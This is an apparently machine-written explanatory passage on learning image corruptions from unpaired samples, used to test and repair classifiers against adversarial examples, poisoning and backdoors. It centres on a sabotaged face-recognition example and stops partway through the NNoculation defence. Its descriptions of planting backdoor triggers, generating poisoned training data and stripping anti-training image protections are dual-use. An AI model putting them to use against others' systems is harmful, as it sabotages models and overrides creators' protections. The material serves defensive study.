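# Generating adversarial and poisoned examples from unlabelled corrupted samples

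## The problem and the basic terms

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph of a face to a person or a photograph of a road sign to a type of sign. Classifiers that do well on clean images often do badly on corrupted ones. The corruption can be natural, such as snow, or added deliberately by an attacker. Engineers who know how the corruption arises can write a program that reproduces it and make as many corrupted images as a test requires. Otherwise, they can train a generative model (a model that produces new data resembling its training data) on a set of clean images and a separate set of corrupted ones, so that the model learns to add the corruption.

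For example, a company might want to identify people from photographs but lack the data to train a classifier, so it downloads one from a third party. It has nine clean, correctly labelled photographs of each of 1,283 people, about 11,500 in total, and the classifier performs well on these. Once the classifier is in use, a monitoring program sets aside 200 suspicious inputs. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sets up this situation with classifiers that the researchers sabotaged themselves. One had a clean accuracy (the share of uncorrupted inputs that a classifier gets right) of 97.89%. When the researchers added a particular pair of sunglasses to the faces, it returned the one name that the saboteur had chosen in 99.98% of cases. This percentage is its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the classifier does what the attacker wants.

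The company could retrain the classifier to ignore the sunglasses if it had thousands of photographs with those sunglasses in them, each labelled with the right name. It has only 200, without names, and doesn't know that the sunglasses are the cause. Someone looking through the photographs might guess the cause. But Veldanda and colleagues also sabotaged classifiers to respond to a colour filter over the whole image, and to a change too faint to see, and looking through the photographs would help much less in those cases.

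### Two distributions and an unknown process

Let $x$ stand for a clean image and $P(x)$ for the clean distribution, which gives the probability of meeting each possible clean image. Let $y$ stand for a corrupted image and $Q(y)$ for the corrupted distribution. The corruption process $T$ connects them:

$$y = T(x, z)$$

Here $z$ is the randomness in the process, such as where the snowflakes fall or the angle of the glasses. We get one sample from $Q$ by drawing a clean image from $P$, drawing $z$ at random and applying $T$.

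Sometimes $T$ is very simple. If an attacker pastes a fixed pattern $p$ into a fixed corner of every image, then $T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$, where $m$ is a mask that is 1 on the pattern's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. This $T$ has no $z$. Snow has no such formula because it whitens the ground, hides edges and dims the light differently in every scene.

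The company has clean images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their classes $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and corrupted images $y_1, \dots, y_k$. It lacks three things:

- the process $T$ itself;
- the pairs $(x, y)$, since nothing records which clean image a corrupted one came from, and often no clean version ever existed (a man who walks up to the camera in sunglasses leaves no second photograph without them);
- in most cases, the class of $y$.

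The goal is a generator $G$ that behaves like $T$. The data provide only indirect evidence of how $T$ behaves, because they show what corrupted images look like as a group but not how any individual image was changed. A function that put sunglasses on every face and also swapped the faces around could reproduce $Q$ perfectly, even though it doesn't behave like $T$. The setup also implicitly assumes that the corrupted images started out as ordinary draws from $P$. If all the snowy photographs come from mountain roads and all the clean ones from cities, a generator may learn to add mountains as well as snow.

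The problem also arises outside security, in work on image quality. *DeFlow* (2021) studies how to learn the noise and blur of real photographs from clean and degraded images that are not matched pairs.

Much of the work on robust classifiers avoids the problem by assuming a particular form of corruption in advance. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023), for example, assumes that an attacker has replaced at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the training samples, and that noise from a specified set, typically noise below some maximum size, disturbs the test inputs. These assumptions make the mathematics tractable, but real attackers need not conform to them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords).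 The attackers who got past its image classifier cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Samples of real attacks are therefore useful even without labels.

### Two meanings of "unlabelled"

A corrupted sample can lack a label in two ways. Its true class may be missing, as when a photograph plainly shows a road sign in snow but nobody has recorded which sign it is. Or it may be uncertain whether the sample is corrupted at all.

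The phishing detector shows how bad this uncertainty can get. It passed the pages it was unsure of to human analysts, and among 4,600 such pages Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, identified 100 that were adversarial, or about 2%. A generator trained on all 4,600 would mostly learn what doubtful web pages look like. In general the suspicious pile follows a mixture,

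$$(1-\rho)\,P' + \rho\,Q,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of truly corrupted samples and $P'$ is the distribution of the clean samples that ended up in the pile by mistake. $P'$ usually differs from $P$, since something odd about those samples attracted suspicion in the first place. The face company does not know $\rho$ either. Neither does the defender in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning sabotaged training sets, who knows neither how many samples the attacker has altered nor which attack produced them, though this defender does have a small set of examples that someone has checked.

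In the term "unlabelled corrupted sample", "unlabelled" means only that the sample's class label is missing. Some methods must also work without knowing whether a sample is corrupted.

### Adversarial examples, poisoned examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained classifier gets it wrong although a person would not. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier takes it for a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains.

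The method needs only one formula. Let $J(\theta, x, c)$ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a classifier with parameters $\theta$ is on image $x$ with true class $c$. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, c)\big)$$

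Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can alter a classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $w$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon w n$. With 10,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the shift is 7, easily enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, and on average the effects cancel. The worst direction depends on the weights, so this $T$ depends on the classifier under attack, unlike snow or sunglasses.

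Adversarial examples are given to a classifier after its training is over, whereas poisoned examples are training examples that someone has made to damage or control the model that learns from them. *SAVA* (2024), a paper on estimating the value of training data, includes a subtle case of poisoning, in which the pixels of frog images are adjusted until a standard image network represents them internally almost as it represents one chosen photograph of a cat. The images are still correctly labelled "frog", which makes the tampering very hard to detect. The attacker wants the finished model to misclassify the chosen cat but treat everything else normally. Cruder poisoning attaches wrong labels, and some attackers want to ruin the model's overall performance.

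A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *SAVA*'s image version, the attacker adds a 10 by 10 pixel square to some of the training images and relabels those images "airplane". The model learns to associate the square with that label, so it later classifies an image of a frog with the square on it as an airplane. The attacker therefore has to intervene twice, during training to plant the backdoor and during use to trigger it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control over both training and test data.

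Ordinary testing does not reveal the poisoned frogs or the backdoor. *SAGE* points out that overall accuracy looks normal in both cases, because the targeted attack changes the answer on only one input and clean test data do not contain the backdoor's trigger.

Researchers disagree about whether backdoors are a form of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues count them as one, but Veldanda and colleagues keep the two apart. In their account of data poisoning, the victim trains the model and owns the training set, including the bad examples, whereas in their backdoor setting the attacker trains the model and the victim receives only the finished product. The distinction matters here because a victim of data poisoning can search the training set for corrupted samples, while the face company has to wait until somebody uses the trigger.

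### Two kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ produces samples, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given sample is real. In the face example, $D$ would see the 200 photographs from the suspicious pile mixed with clean photographs that $G$ had altered. Training adjusts the two networks against each other:

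$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(x))\big)\big]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise this quantity, which rewards telling real images from generated ones, and the generator's parameters to lower it, which rewards images that the discriminator mistakes for real. A generator can also start from random numbers instead of a clean image, and it then creates new corrupted images rather than altering existing ones. To alter existing images, researchers often use CycleGAN, which adds a second generator that converts corrupted images back to clean ones.

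GANs are hard to train. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes two common failures. If one network gets far ahead of the other, the training signal fades and neither improves. Even when the two stay in balance, the generator may settle on a few outputs that score well and ignore the variety of the real data, which is called mode collapse. A snow generator with mode collapse might add the same flurry to every photograph, and a classifier trained on its output would learn to handle only that flurry.

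A diffusion model works without a discriminator. It starts from the observation that ruining an image is easy: add a little random noise, repeat many times, and only noise remains. In symbols, the image after $s$ steps is

$$y_s = \sqrt{a_s}\,y_0 + \sqrt{1-a_s}\;e,$$

where $y_0$ is the original image, $e$ is random noise and $a_s$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $s$ grows. A network receives $y_s$ and $s$ and learns to predict $e$. Once it can do so at every noise level, it can run the process backwards, starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step until an image emerges that looks like the training data. Train it on corrupted images and it produces corrupted images. There is no contest between two networks to keep in balance, but producing one image takes many passes through the network where a GAN takes one. A diffusion model can also work from a clean image, if the user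 adds noise to that image only part of the way and lets the model remove it: the broad layout survives and the details come from the model.

### What a learned generator is for

One use of $G$ is to test a classifier. The tester runs $G$ over the labelled clean photographs, gives the results to the classifier, and counts the errors. The right answer for each generated image usually comes from label transfer: $G(x)$ takes the class label of the clean image $x$ it was made from. Because the tester has both $x$ and $G(x)$, a changed answer suggests that the alteration caused the change. Bauer and Bindschaedler report the same design in tests for unfairness, where a generative model alters an attribute such as skin colour and the tester checks whether the output changes. However, the classifier may be reacting to a flaw in the generator's output that real snow or real sunglasses would never produce.

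The defender can also use a generator to repair the classifier, by adding the generated images, with their transferred labels, to the training data and training again. The idea is older than learned generators. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples while keeping the original labels, and described this as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". On handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they had a formula for the corruption and could compute fresh examples at every step of training. When $T$ is unknown, the defender has to use the generator instead of a formula.

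The remaining use is attack, where a generator may make poisoned data harder to spot or quicker to produce, even though an attacker who has designed a trigger does not need to learn it from samples. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) adds the target classifier to a GAN as a third component, so that the generator learns to make training samples that look genuine but lower the classifier's accuracy. A generator that imitates a trigger can be used for defence or attack, depending on how its samples are labelled. Training on faces with the sunglasses teaches a classifier to ignore the sunglasses if the faces are labelled with the right names, but teaches it the backdoor if they are labelled with the attacker's chosen name.

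Defenders find the approach attractive mainly because of label transfer. In the face company's case, labelling the 200 suspicious photographs by hand would mean recognising each face among 1,283 candidates, and would cover at most 200 of those people. A generator can instead be trained on the same 200 photographs without names and then applied to all of the company's clean photographs. This yields about 11,500 altered faces with known names, nine for every person.

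All of this depends on the alteration preserving the class. For a formula like the one behind the panda, the limit $\epsilon$ ensures this, since a change too small to see cannot turn a panda into something else. A learned generator has no such limit. The discriminator checks only whether an image looks as if it belongs in the corrupted pile, so a generator that changed the face while adding the sunglasses would pass, and its images would enter the training set with the wrong names. Even a perfect imitation of $T$ can produce mislabelled images if the corruption itself destroys the class. When snow completely covers a speed limit sign, for example, the transferred label gives a number that the image no longer shows.

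## How a corruption can be learned without before-and-after pairs

A discriminator alone does not require a generator to keep a face the same while adding sunglasses to it. CycleGAN, which Veldanda and colleagues applied to triggers, partly solves this problem. Zhu, Park and colleagues introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) to translate between two unmatched collections of images, such as 854 winter and 1,273 summer photographs of Yosemite. It requires an image translated to the other collection and back to match the original, a constraint called cycle consistency. Neither collection needs class labels.

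### The CycleGAN objective and one training step

CycleGAN has two generators. $G$ turns clean images into corrupted ones, and $F$ turns corrupted images into clean ones. Each has its own discriminator: $D_Y$ compares the output of $G$ with real corrupted images, and $D_X$ compares the output of $F$ with real clean ones. The full objective is

$$\min_{G,F}\max_{D_X,D_Y}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(G,D_Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(F,D_X)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F).$$

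The first adversarial loss is the ordinary GAN objective, with $D_Y$ as the discriminator. The second has the same form with the two sets exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(F,D_X)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log D_X(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\log(1-D_X(F(y)))]$$

The cycle loss measures how far each image is from its original after a round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\|F(G(x))-x\|_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\|G(F(y))-y\|_1\big]$$

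Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and $\lambda$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 10, fixes how much the round trip counts. They sometimes add an identity loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\|G(y)-y\|_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\|F(x)-x\|_1\big],$$

which penalises $G$ for altering an image that is already corrupted and $F$ for altering one that is already clean. They introduced it because a generator that turned Monet's paintings into photographs kept turning daytime scenes into sunsets, which neither of the other losses discourages.

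In practice Zhu and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors, which make training more stable. One training step then goes as follows.

1. Draw one clean photograph $x$ and one corrupted photograph $y$ at random. They will almost always show different people.
2. Compute $G(x)$ and its return trip $F(G(x))$, then $F(y)$ and its return trip $G(F(y))$.
3. Add up the generators' penalties. Suppose $D_Y$ gives $G(x)$ a score of 0.3, where 1 means real. The adversarial penalty is $(0.3-1)^2=0.49$. If $F(G(x))$ differs from $x$ by 0.05 per pixel on average, and we average the cycle loss over pixels, it adds $10\times0.05=0.5$. The trip that starts from $y$ contributes two more terms of the same kind. Adjust both generators slightly to lower the total.
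4. Adjust $D_Y$ so that its score for $y$ moves towards 1 and its score for a generated image moves towards 0, and do the same for $D_X$. The generated images come from a store of the last 50, because training against only the newest ones tends to make the networks oscillate.

Training repeats this for 200 passes through the data, with smaller and smaller adjustments during the second hundred.

It is hard to say how much the cycle loss contributes. Zhu and colleagues tested it on converting street photographs into maps that label each pixel as road, tree, building and so on. CycleGAN labelled 58% of pixels correctly. Without the cycle loss, the generator scored 53% even though it produced the same map for every photograph, so a score in the fifties doesn't show that a generator uses its input. A comparable network trained on matched pairs reached 85%. In the opposite direction, from label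 maps to photographs, the cycle loss made almost no difference to the score (52% with it, 51% without).

### Why matching the two sets does not settle the process

Suppose each "image" is a single number, the clean distribution $P$ is the normal distribution $N(0,1)$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true corruption adds 2:

$$T(x)=x+2,\qquad Q=N(2,1).$$

The generator $G(x)=2-x$ also produces outputs that follow $N(2,1)$, because flipping the sign of a standard normal variable leaves its distribution unchanged. No discriminator can therefore distinguish its outputs from real corrupted data. The cycle loss doesn't rule it out either, because with $F(y)=2-y$ the round trip gives $F(G(x))=2-(2-x)=x$ exactly. The generator is still wrong, since it maps an input of 1 to 1 when the correct output is 3.

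One remedy is to penalise large changes. The true map always moves its input by 2, so its mean squared change is 4. For the false map it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2-2x)^2\big]=4+4\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]=8,$$

and the penalty picks the right answer. But it does so only because the true corruption here changes its inputs little. Had the real process been $y=2-x$, a one-dimensional version of a photographic negative, the same penalty would have picked $x+2$ and been wrong. The identity loss also favours the true map in this example, at 4 against about 4.67, although it penalises the true map as well, since adding 2 to an already corrupted number moves it again.

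With one number per image, these are the only two continuous and invertible maps that fit. With thousands of pixels there are infinitely many. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) describe how they arise in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. Let $m$ be any function that rearranges the clean images among themselves while leaving $P$ unchanged. Then applying $m$ followed by $T$ also produces $Q$. In the example, $m(x)=-x$. Such rearrangements exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions, according to earlier work they cite. Requiring the map to be invertible therefore rules out some candidates but still leaves more than one, as *AlignFlow* (2019) also concludes for a model that is invertible by construction.

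For label transfer, the worst rearrangements are those that move images between classes. Suppose half of the clean photographs show stop signs and half show speed limit signs, and the snowy photographs divide the same way. A generator could turn every stop sign into a snowy speed limit sign and every speed limit sign into a snowy stop sign, and $F$ could reverse the exchange. Every transferred label would then be wrong, even though the output has the right mixture of signs and $F$ recovers the original photographs perfectly.

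Unequal class sizes make label swaps less likely but don't rule them out. If 70% of the signs in both sets are stop signs, a complete swap produces only 30% snowy stop signs, and the discriminator can detect the shortage. But a generator could still match the 70:30 split with a partial swap. Out of every 100 photographs, it could turn 30 of the 70 stop signs into speed limit signs and all 30 speed limit signs into stop signs, which mislabels 60 images. A neural network is less likely to learn this map than a complete swap, because it would have to treat some stop signs quite differently from others that look much the same.

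Zhu and colleagues report that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when it converted photographs into label maps. They suggest that resolving this ambiguity may require some form of labelling.

Unequal class shares do damage when they differ between the two sets. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) varied the share of tumour images in the target set from 0% to 100% and translated 300 new scans, 53% of which showed tumours. As the share of tumour images in the target set rose, a classifier diagnosed tumours in more of CycleGAN's translated scans. Even the correct map would have scored badly with the discriminator, because its output would not have matched the target set's share of tumours. The face company has the same problem. Its 200 suspicious photographs show at most 200 of its 1,283 people, so a generator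 can lower its loss by making other people look more like the people in those photographs.

Class labels on both sets would largely remove the danger. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on the result that the intended map is the only solution if the generator has to match several sufficiently different subsets at once, such as stop signs to snowy stop signs and speed limit signs to snowy speed limit signs. But this requires somebody to label the corrupted images, which label transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

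### Random corruption and hidden signals

CycleGAN's generator $G$ is a fixed function of its input, so it always adds the same snowflakes in the same places to a given photograph. Real snow also depends on the randomness $z$. Feeding random numbers to $G$ does not solve the problem, because of the cycle loss. After $F$ removes the snow from a snowy photograph $y$, $G$ must put back exactly the flakes that were in $y$, although the clean photograph should contain no record of where they fell. The loss is lowest if $G$ ignores its random numbers and $F$ leaves a faint record of the flakes in the clean photograph. MUNIT, a later translator that researchers have used to add snow to traffic signs, gives the generator a separate random input for style.

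CycleGAN learns to leave such records. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, yet the other generator restored every dot to its place when it turned the map back into a photograph. Street maps don't normally show dots on roofs, and many different photographs correspond to the same map, so recovering the photograph exactly should have been impossible. When the researchers amplified the contrast in the map's seemingly plain areas, they found a fine pattern that real maps lack.

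They then measured how fragile the information was by adding noise to the generated map before converting it back to a photograph. Noise of about 3 levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little harm. The information was therefore mostly in a faint signal that changes rapidly between neighbouring pixels, rather than in the visible map.

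Chu and colleagues connect this with adversarial examples. For almost any map, they could find an invisible change that made the second generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice. The cycle loss has much the same form as that attack's objective, so training CycleGAN amounts to training one generator to produce adversarial inputs for the other. The second generator also adapted as training went on, and smaller and smaller changes to the map were enough to control it.

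They did not train a classifier on CycleGAN's output, but their result suggests a risk in doing so. In the face company's case, $G$ covers a person's eyes with sunglasses and $F$ has to restore them, so the cycle loss rewards $G$ for encoding the eyes invisibly elsewhere in the picture. A classifier trained on these pictures with transferred names might learn to predict the name partly from the encoded eyes. It would then do well on generated faces, including new ones, but worse on photographs of people wearing real sunglasses, which don't contain the encoding.

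The consequence could be worse for a classifier with a backdoor, because the signal might act as a second trigger. The retrained classifier would then give the right name for images with both sunglasses and the signal, but still give the attacker's name for images with sunglasses alone. In tests, the reverse could happen, and a classifier that handles real sunglasses correctly might fail on generated ones because of the signal. An easy check is to compress the generated images or add slight noise to them, since either destroyed the hidden information in the maps experiment. If the classifier's answers change, it was probably relying on the signal. Accuracy on real corrupted images is better evidence, but measuring it requires at least a few labelled ones.

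### DeFlow: modelling the randomness directly

*DeFlow* has no discriminator and no cycle loss. It uses a normalising flow, an invertible network $f$ that converts an image into a list of numbers, called its latent code, and can convert the code back without loss. Training shapes $f$ so that the codes of clean images follow a standard normal distribution. The method then assumes that corruption is simple in this latent space, where it amounts to adding random numbers $u$:

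$$z_x\sim N(0,I),\qquad z_y=z_x+u,\qquad u\sim N(\mu_u,\Sigma_u),\qquad u\text{ independent of }z_x.$$

To corrupt an image, we encode it, draw $u$, add it and decode:

$$y=f^{-1}\big(f(x)+u\big).$$

A new draw of $u$ gives a different corrupted version of the same photograph. Although $u$ is plain Gaussian noise, the decoder can turn it into a complicated corruption that depends on the image.

Because $f$ is invertible, the model can compute how probable it considers any clean or corrupted image:

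$$p(x)=|\det Df(x)|\;N\big(f(x);0,I\big),\qquad p(y)=|\det Df(y)|\;N\big(f(y);\mu_u,I+\Sigma_u\big).$$

The determinant accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around the image. Training adjusts $f$, $\mu_u$ and $\Sigma_u$ so that the real clean images become probable under the first formula and the real corrupted images under the second. This requires no information about which clean image corresponds to which corrupted image.

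The earlier one-dimensional example shows how this avoids the ambiguity. The model estimates the mean of $u$ as the difference between the two means, which is 2, and its variance as the difference between the two variances, which is $1-1=0$. So $u$ always equals 2, and the model learns $y=x+2$. It cannot learn $y=2-x$, because $2-x=x+(2-2x)$ and the added part then depends on $x$. The independence assumption rules this out, not the data, so *DeFlow* would still learn $y=x+2$ if the true process were $y=2-x$.

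For images, the flow also needs $h(x)$ as input, which is a copy of the image shrunk by a factor of 4 or 8 with a little noise added. The shrinking should remove the corruption but keep the content, so that $h$ is the same for an image before and after corruption. Including $h(x)$ keeps the generated image close to its source. When the researchers removed it, colours shifted strongly and images became blurred.

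To test the method, they used it to corrupt clean images, trained a super-resolution network (one that enlarges and sharpens images) on the resulting pairs, and applied the network to other corrupted photographs. The table gives the LPIPS distance between the restored and true images on two benchmarks with artificial corruption, where lower is better. LPIPS compares images by the internal features of a neural network and tracks human judgement fairly well.

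| Corruption used to make training pairs | Noise and compression (AIM 2019) | Correlated noise (NTIRE 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.659 |
| Plain white noise, tuned to the benchmark | 0.406 | 0.237 |
| Hand-designed (Impressionism) | 0.420 | 0.226 |
| Learned by a CycleGAN method, with its own super-resolution network | 0.476 | 0.417 |
| Learned by *DeFlow* | 0.349 | 0.218 |

One other learned method, DASR, scored 0.346 on the first benchmark, but it trains on LPIPS directly, and people preferred its images to *DeFlow*'s only 36% of the time. On the second benchmark, *DeFlow* did worse with people than the table suggests: they slightly preferred the results from plain white noise and from the hand-designed corruption. On real photographs from an old iPhone, viewers were about evenly divided between *DeFlow* and the hand-designed method. Learning the corruption helped most clearly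 where simple noise imitated it poorly.

*DeFlow* would probably be less useful for triggers and snow than for noise and compression, which mostly affect fine detail that disappears when the image shrinks. A pair of sunglasses is still visible at an eighth of the size, and a colour filter over the whole image remains visible at any size. In these cases $h$ would show which set an image came from, so training would do less to make the flow learn the difference.

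### Newer methods

Research since *DeFlow* has largely moved to diffusion models and related techniques. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Based Unpaired Data Learning for Inverse Problems*, address the same difficulty, that the two sets of samples do not determine how clean and corrupted images go together. Their method, LUD-DIF, constructs approximate pairs. It adds random noise to a corrupted image $y$ until the noise hides most of the corruption but not the main shapes. A diffusion model trained on clean images then removes the noise, treating the result as a noisy clean image, which produces a plausible clean partner $x$ for $y$. A second diffusion model learns from such pairs to generate $y$ from $x$.

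Too little noise leaves the corruption visible, so the diffusion model is working on an image unlike anything in its training, while too much noise produces a partner that no longer resembles $y$. Bao and colleagues show that when the corruption is itself white Gaussian noise, no more needs to be added, and the pairing is exact provided the diffusion model starts from the step with the matching noise level. For other corruptions, the method assumes that added noise hides the corruption before it hides the picture, and the error depends on how well this assumption holds. It is reasonable for grain in a photograph, but sunglasses are as large and distinct as the eyes they cover, so noise that hides one would hide the other.

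Bao and colleagues report strong results with LUD-DIF on denoising and super-resolution of natural images. Meanti, Ryckeboer and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Imaging Inverse Problems with Diffusion Distribution Matching*, learn an explicit model of the camera's blur from small unpaired sets. They report that their method deblurs better than other methods that lack pairs, and matches the best methods at super-resolution when the blur is unknown. *Unsupervised Real-World Super-Resolution via Rectified Flow Degradation Modelling* (2025) also produces training pairs for super-resolution. It uses rectified flow, a relative of diffusion that samples faster because it moves from noise to image along straighter paths.

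The latest work in this line, *Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching for Inverse Problems with Unpaired Data* (2026), points to a weakness of comparing only corrupted images. If the corruption nearly erases part of an image, as heavy blur does to fine texture, a mistake in modelling that part barely shows in the corrupted output. The mistake still matters when the model is used to restore images, so the method also restores the real corrupted images and compares the results with clean images.

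These methods have worked well on blur, noise and loss of resolution, which rarely make one class look like another. Good results on these corruptions are weak evidence that the same methods would preserve a face's identity or the number on a sign when a corruption covers part of the face or sign.

### Learning without any clean images

Sometimes there is no clean set. Medical scanners and microscopes, for example, may never produce a noise-free image. *GAN2GAN* (Cha, Park and colleagues, 2019) learns the noise from single noisy images, under the assumptions that the noise averages zero, is added to the image, and is independent of what the image shows.

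The method first finds smooth patches, such as areas of plain background. The true image hardly varies there, so subtracting the patch's average leaves a sample of the noise. A GAN trained on these samples learns to generate similar noise. A second generator produces a rough clean version of each image, and a discriminator checks whether the rough version plus generated noise looks like a real noisy image. A third generator turns the rough version back into the noisy one, which provides a cycle loss.

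The researchers can then add two different draws of generated noise to each rough image and train a denoising network to predict one noisy copy from the other. For example, a pixel whose underlying value is 100 might be 97 and 106 in the two copies. The noise in the second copy can't be predicted from the first and averages zero, so the network's best prediction is its best estimate of the underlying value. The researchers then replace the rough images with the denoiser's output on the real images and repeat the procedure.

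On 68 test photographs with white noise of standard deviation 25 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the rough generator scored 24.16 decibels of PSNR, a logarithmic measure of closeness to the clean image. Three rounds of the procedure raised this to 28.23, 28.82 and 28.96. A denoiser trained with the real clean images and the same generated noise reached 29.11. When neighbouring pixels had related noise of the same strength, GAN2GAN scored 28.01 and a network trained on clean images with white noise scored 27.39, so having the right kind of noise mattered more than having clean images.

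All of this depends on assumptions that the corruptions in security work break. Sunglasses darken the face, so their effect does not average to zero, and they always cover the eyes, so it is not independent of the image. The panda's perturbation depends on both the picture and the classifier. In the single-number example, someone who sees only $N(2,1)$ cannot tell whether the clean data were $N(0,1)$ and the corruption added 2, or the clean data were $N(2,1)$ and nothing happened. Assuming zero-mean noise wrongly rules out the shift in this case. Similarly, if every available face wore the same sunglasses, a model could not learn that they were a corruption. Cha and colleagues leave image-dependent noise to future work.

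Kaneko and Harada (2020), in *Blur, Noise, and Compression Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, go beyond additive noise but assume the corruption has a known form, with blur followed by noise and then JPEG compression. Separate generators learn the clean images, the shape of the blur, the noise and the compression quality, all from degraded images. This leaves some ambiguity, because the final output is still right if one generator produces slightly blurred "clean" images and another adds slightly too little blur. They therefore let the model bypass the blur and compression steps where they are unnecessary, and add losses that keep images consistent before and after each step.

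### What a few true pairs add

In the example with single numbers, one true pair is enough. If we know that 0.5 became 2.5, then $x+2$ fits and $2-x$, which gives 1.5, does not. Only a pair with $x=0$ would be useless, because both maps give 2, and the chance of drawing exactly 0 is zero. Shrestha and colleagues prove more generally that one pair identifies the true map if each input value affects only some of the output values, in a pattern that lets the method tell the inputs apart, and some further technical conditions hold. They add that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results on images of 128 by 128 pixels. But the theorem also requires the corruption to be invertible and have no randomness, which excludes sunglasses, because they destroy the pixels they cover, and snow, because it is random.

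*BridgePure* provides evidence that pairs are valuable in practice. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied tools that some people use to protect their pictures from unauthorised training. These tools alter images almost invisibly so that a model trained on them learns little. Anyone can submit an image to such a tool and get the altered version back, which makes a true pair. The researchers collected 500 to 4,000 pairs this way and trained a diffusion-type model to undo the alteration rather than add it.

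On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained on unaltered images reached 94.0% accuracy. EM, one form of protection, cut this to 23.8%. Cleaning the images with *BridgePure*, using 500 pairs, restored accuracy to 93.6%. AVATAR, an earlier method that used 50,000 unaltered images but no pairs, reached 88.5%. Another form of protection, TAP, was harder to remove. With 500 pairs, accuracy rose only to 86.8%, below the best earlier method, but with 4,000 it reached 92.9%. These figures are the best of four settings for each case, and the methods differ in more than their data, so the gap overstates what pairs alone contribute. Still, on the 100-class version of the data, 500 pairs did far more to defeat the protection than mixing 4,000 unaltered images into the training set.

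*BridgePure* could get its before-and-after pairs because the alteration was available on demand. The face company cannot ask the saboteur to alter a photograph. If someone there suspected the sunglasses, the company could photograph a few employees with and without similar ones, but until then it has only the two unmatched sets.

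## Recovering a backdoor trigger from inputs set aside in use

An attacker can choose almost any pattern as a backdoor's trigger, so a defender with only clean images has little idea what to look for. But the backdoor is useless to the attacker until the classifier receives an input containing the real trigger, and the defender can keep a copy of that input. NNoculation, the defence behind the face company example, partly repairs the classifier before use, collects suspicious inputs during use, trains a CycleGAN on them and then repairs the classifier again. It has to do this without class labels for the collected inputs and without knowing which of them are clean.

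### The first repair

The company starts with the downloaded network and its own clean photographs. Veldanda and colleagues make noisy copies of the clean photographs by replacing a fraction of the pixels with random values, keep the correct labels, and retrain the network on the clean and noisy photographs together. They reason that noise makes the network rely more on the rest of the image, and that some of the noise may resemble part of the trigger. They also raise the learning rate, so that each training step moves the network further from the behaviour the attacker trained into it.

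Too high a learning rate or too much noise harms the network's ordinary performance. They try several learning rates with six noise levels, from 10% to 60% of the pixels, and discard any version that loses more than 3 percentage points of clean accuracy. They then choose the highest learning rate among the remaining versions, and the highest noise level at that rate. One traffic-sign network started with 91.34% clean accuracy, so the cut-off was 88.34%. No version passed at a learning rate of 0.005 or above. At 0.004, only the version with 60% noise passed, with 88.46%, so they chose it. The company could follow the same rule without knowing anything about the trigger, because the rule depends only on clean accuracy.

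### The quarantine and the second repair

The company then runs the original network and the partly repaired one side by side. When a man in the attacker's sunglasses walks up to the camera, the original network returns the name the attacker chose, but the repaired network often returns a different one. On clean photographs the two networks usually agree.

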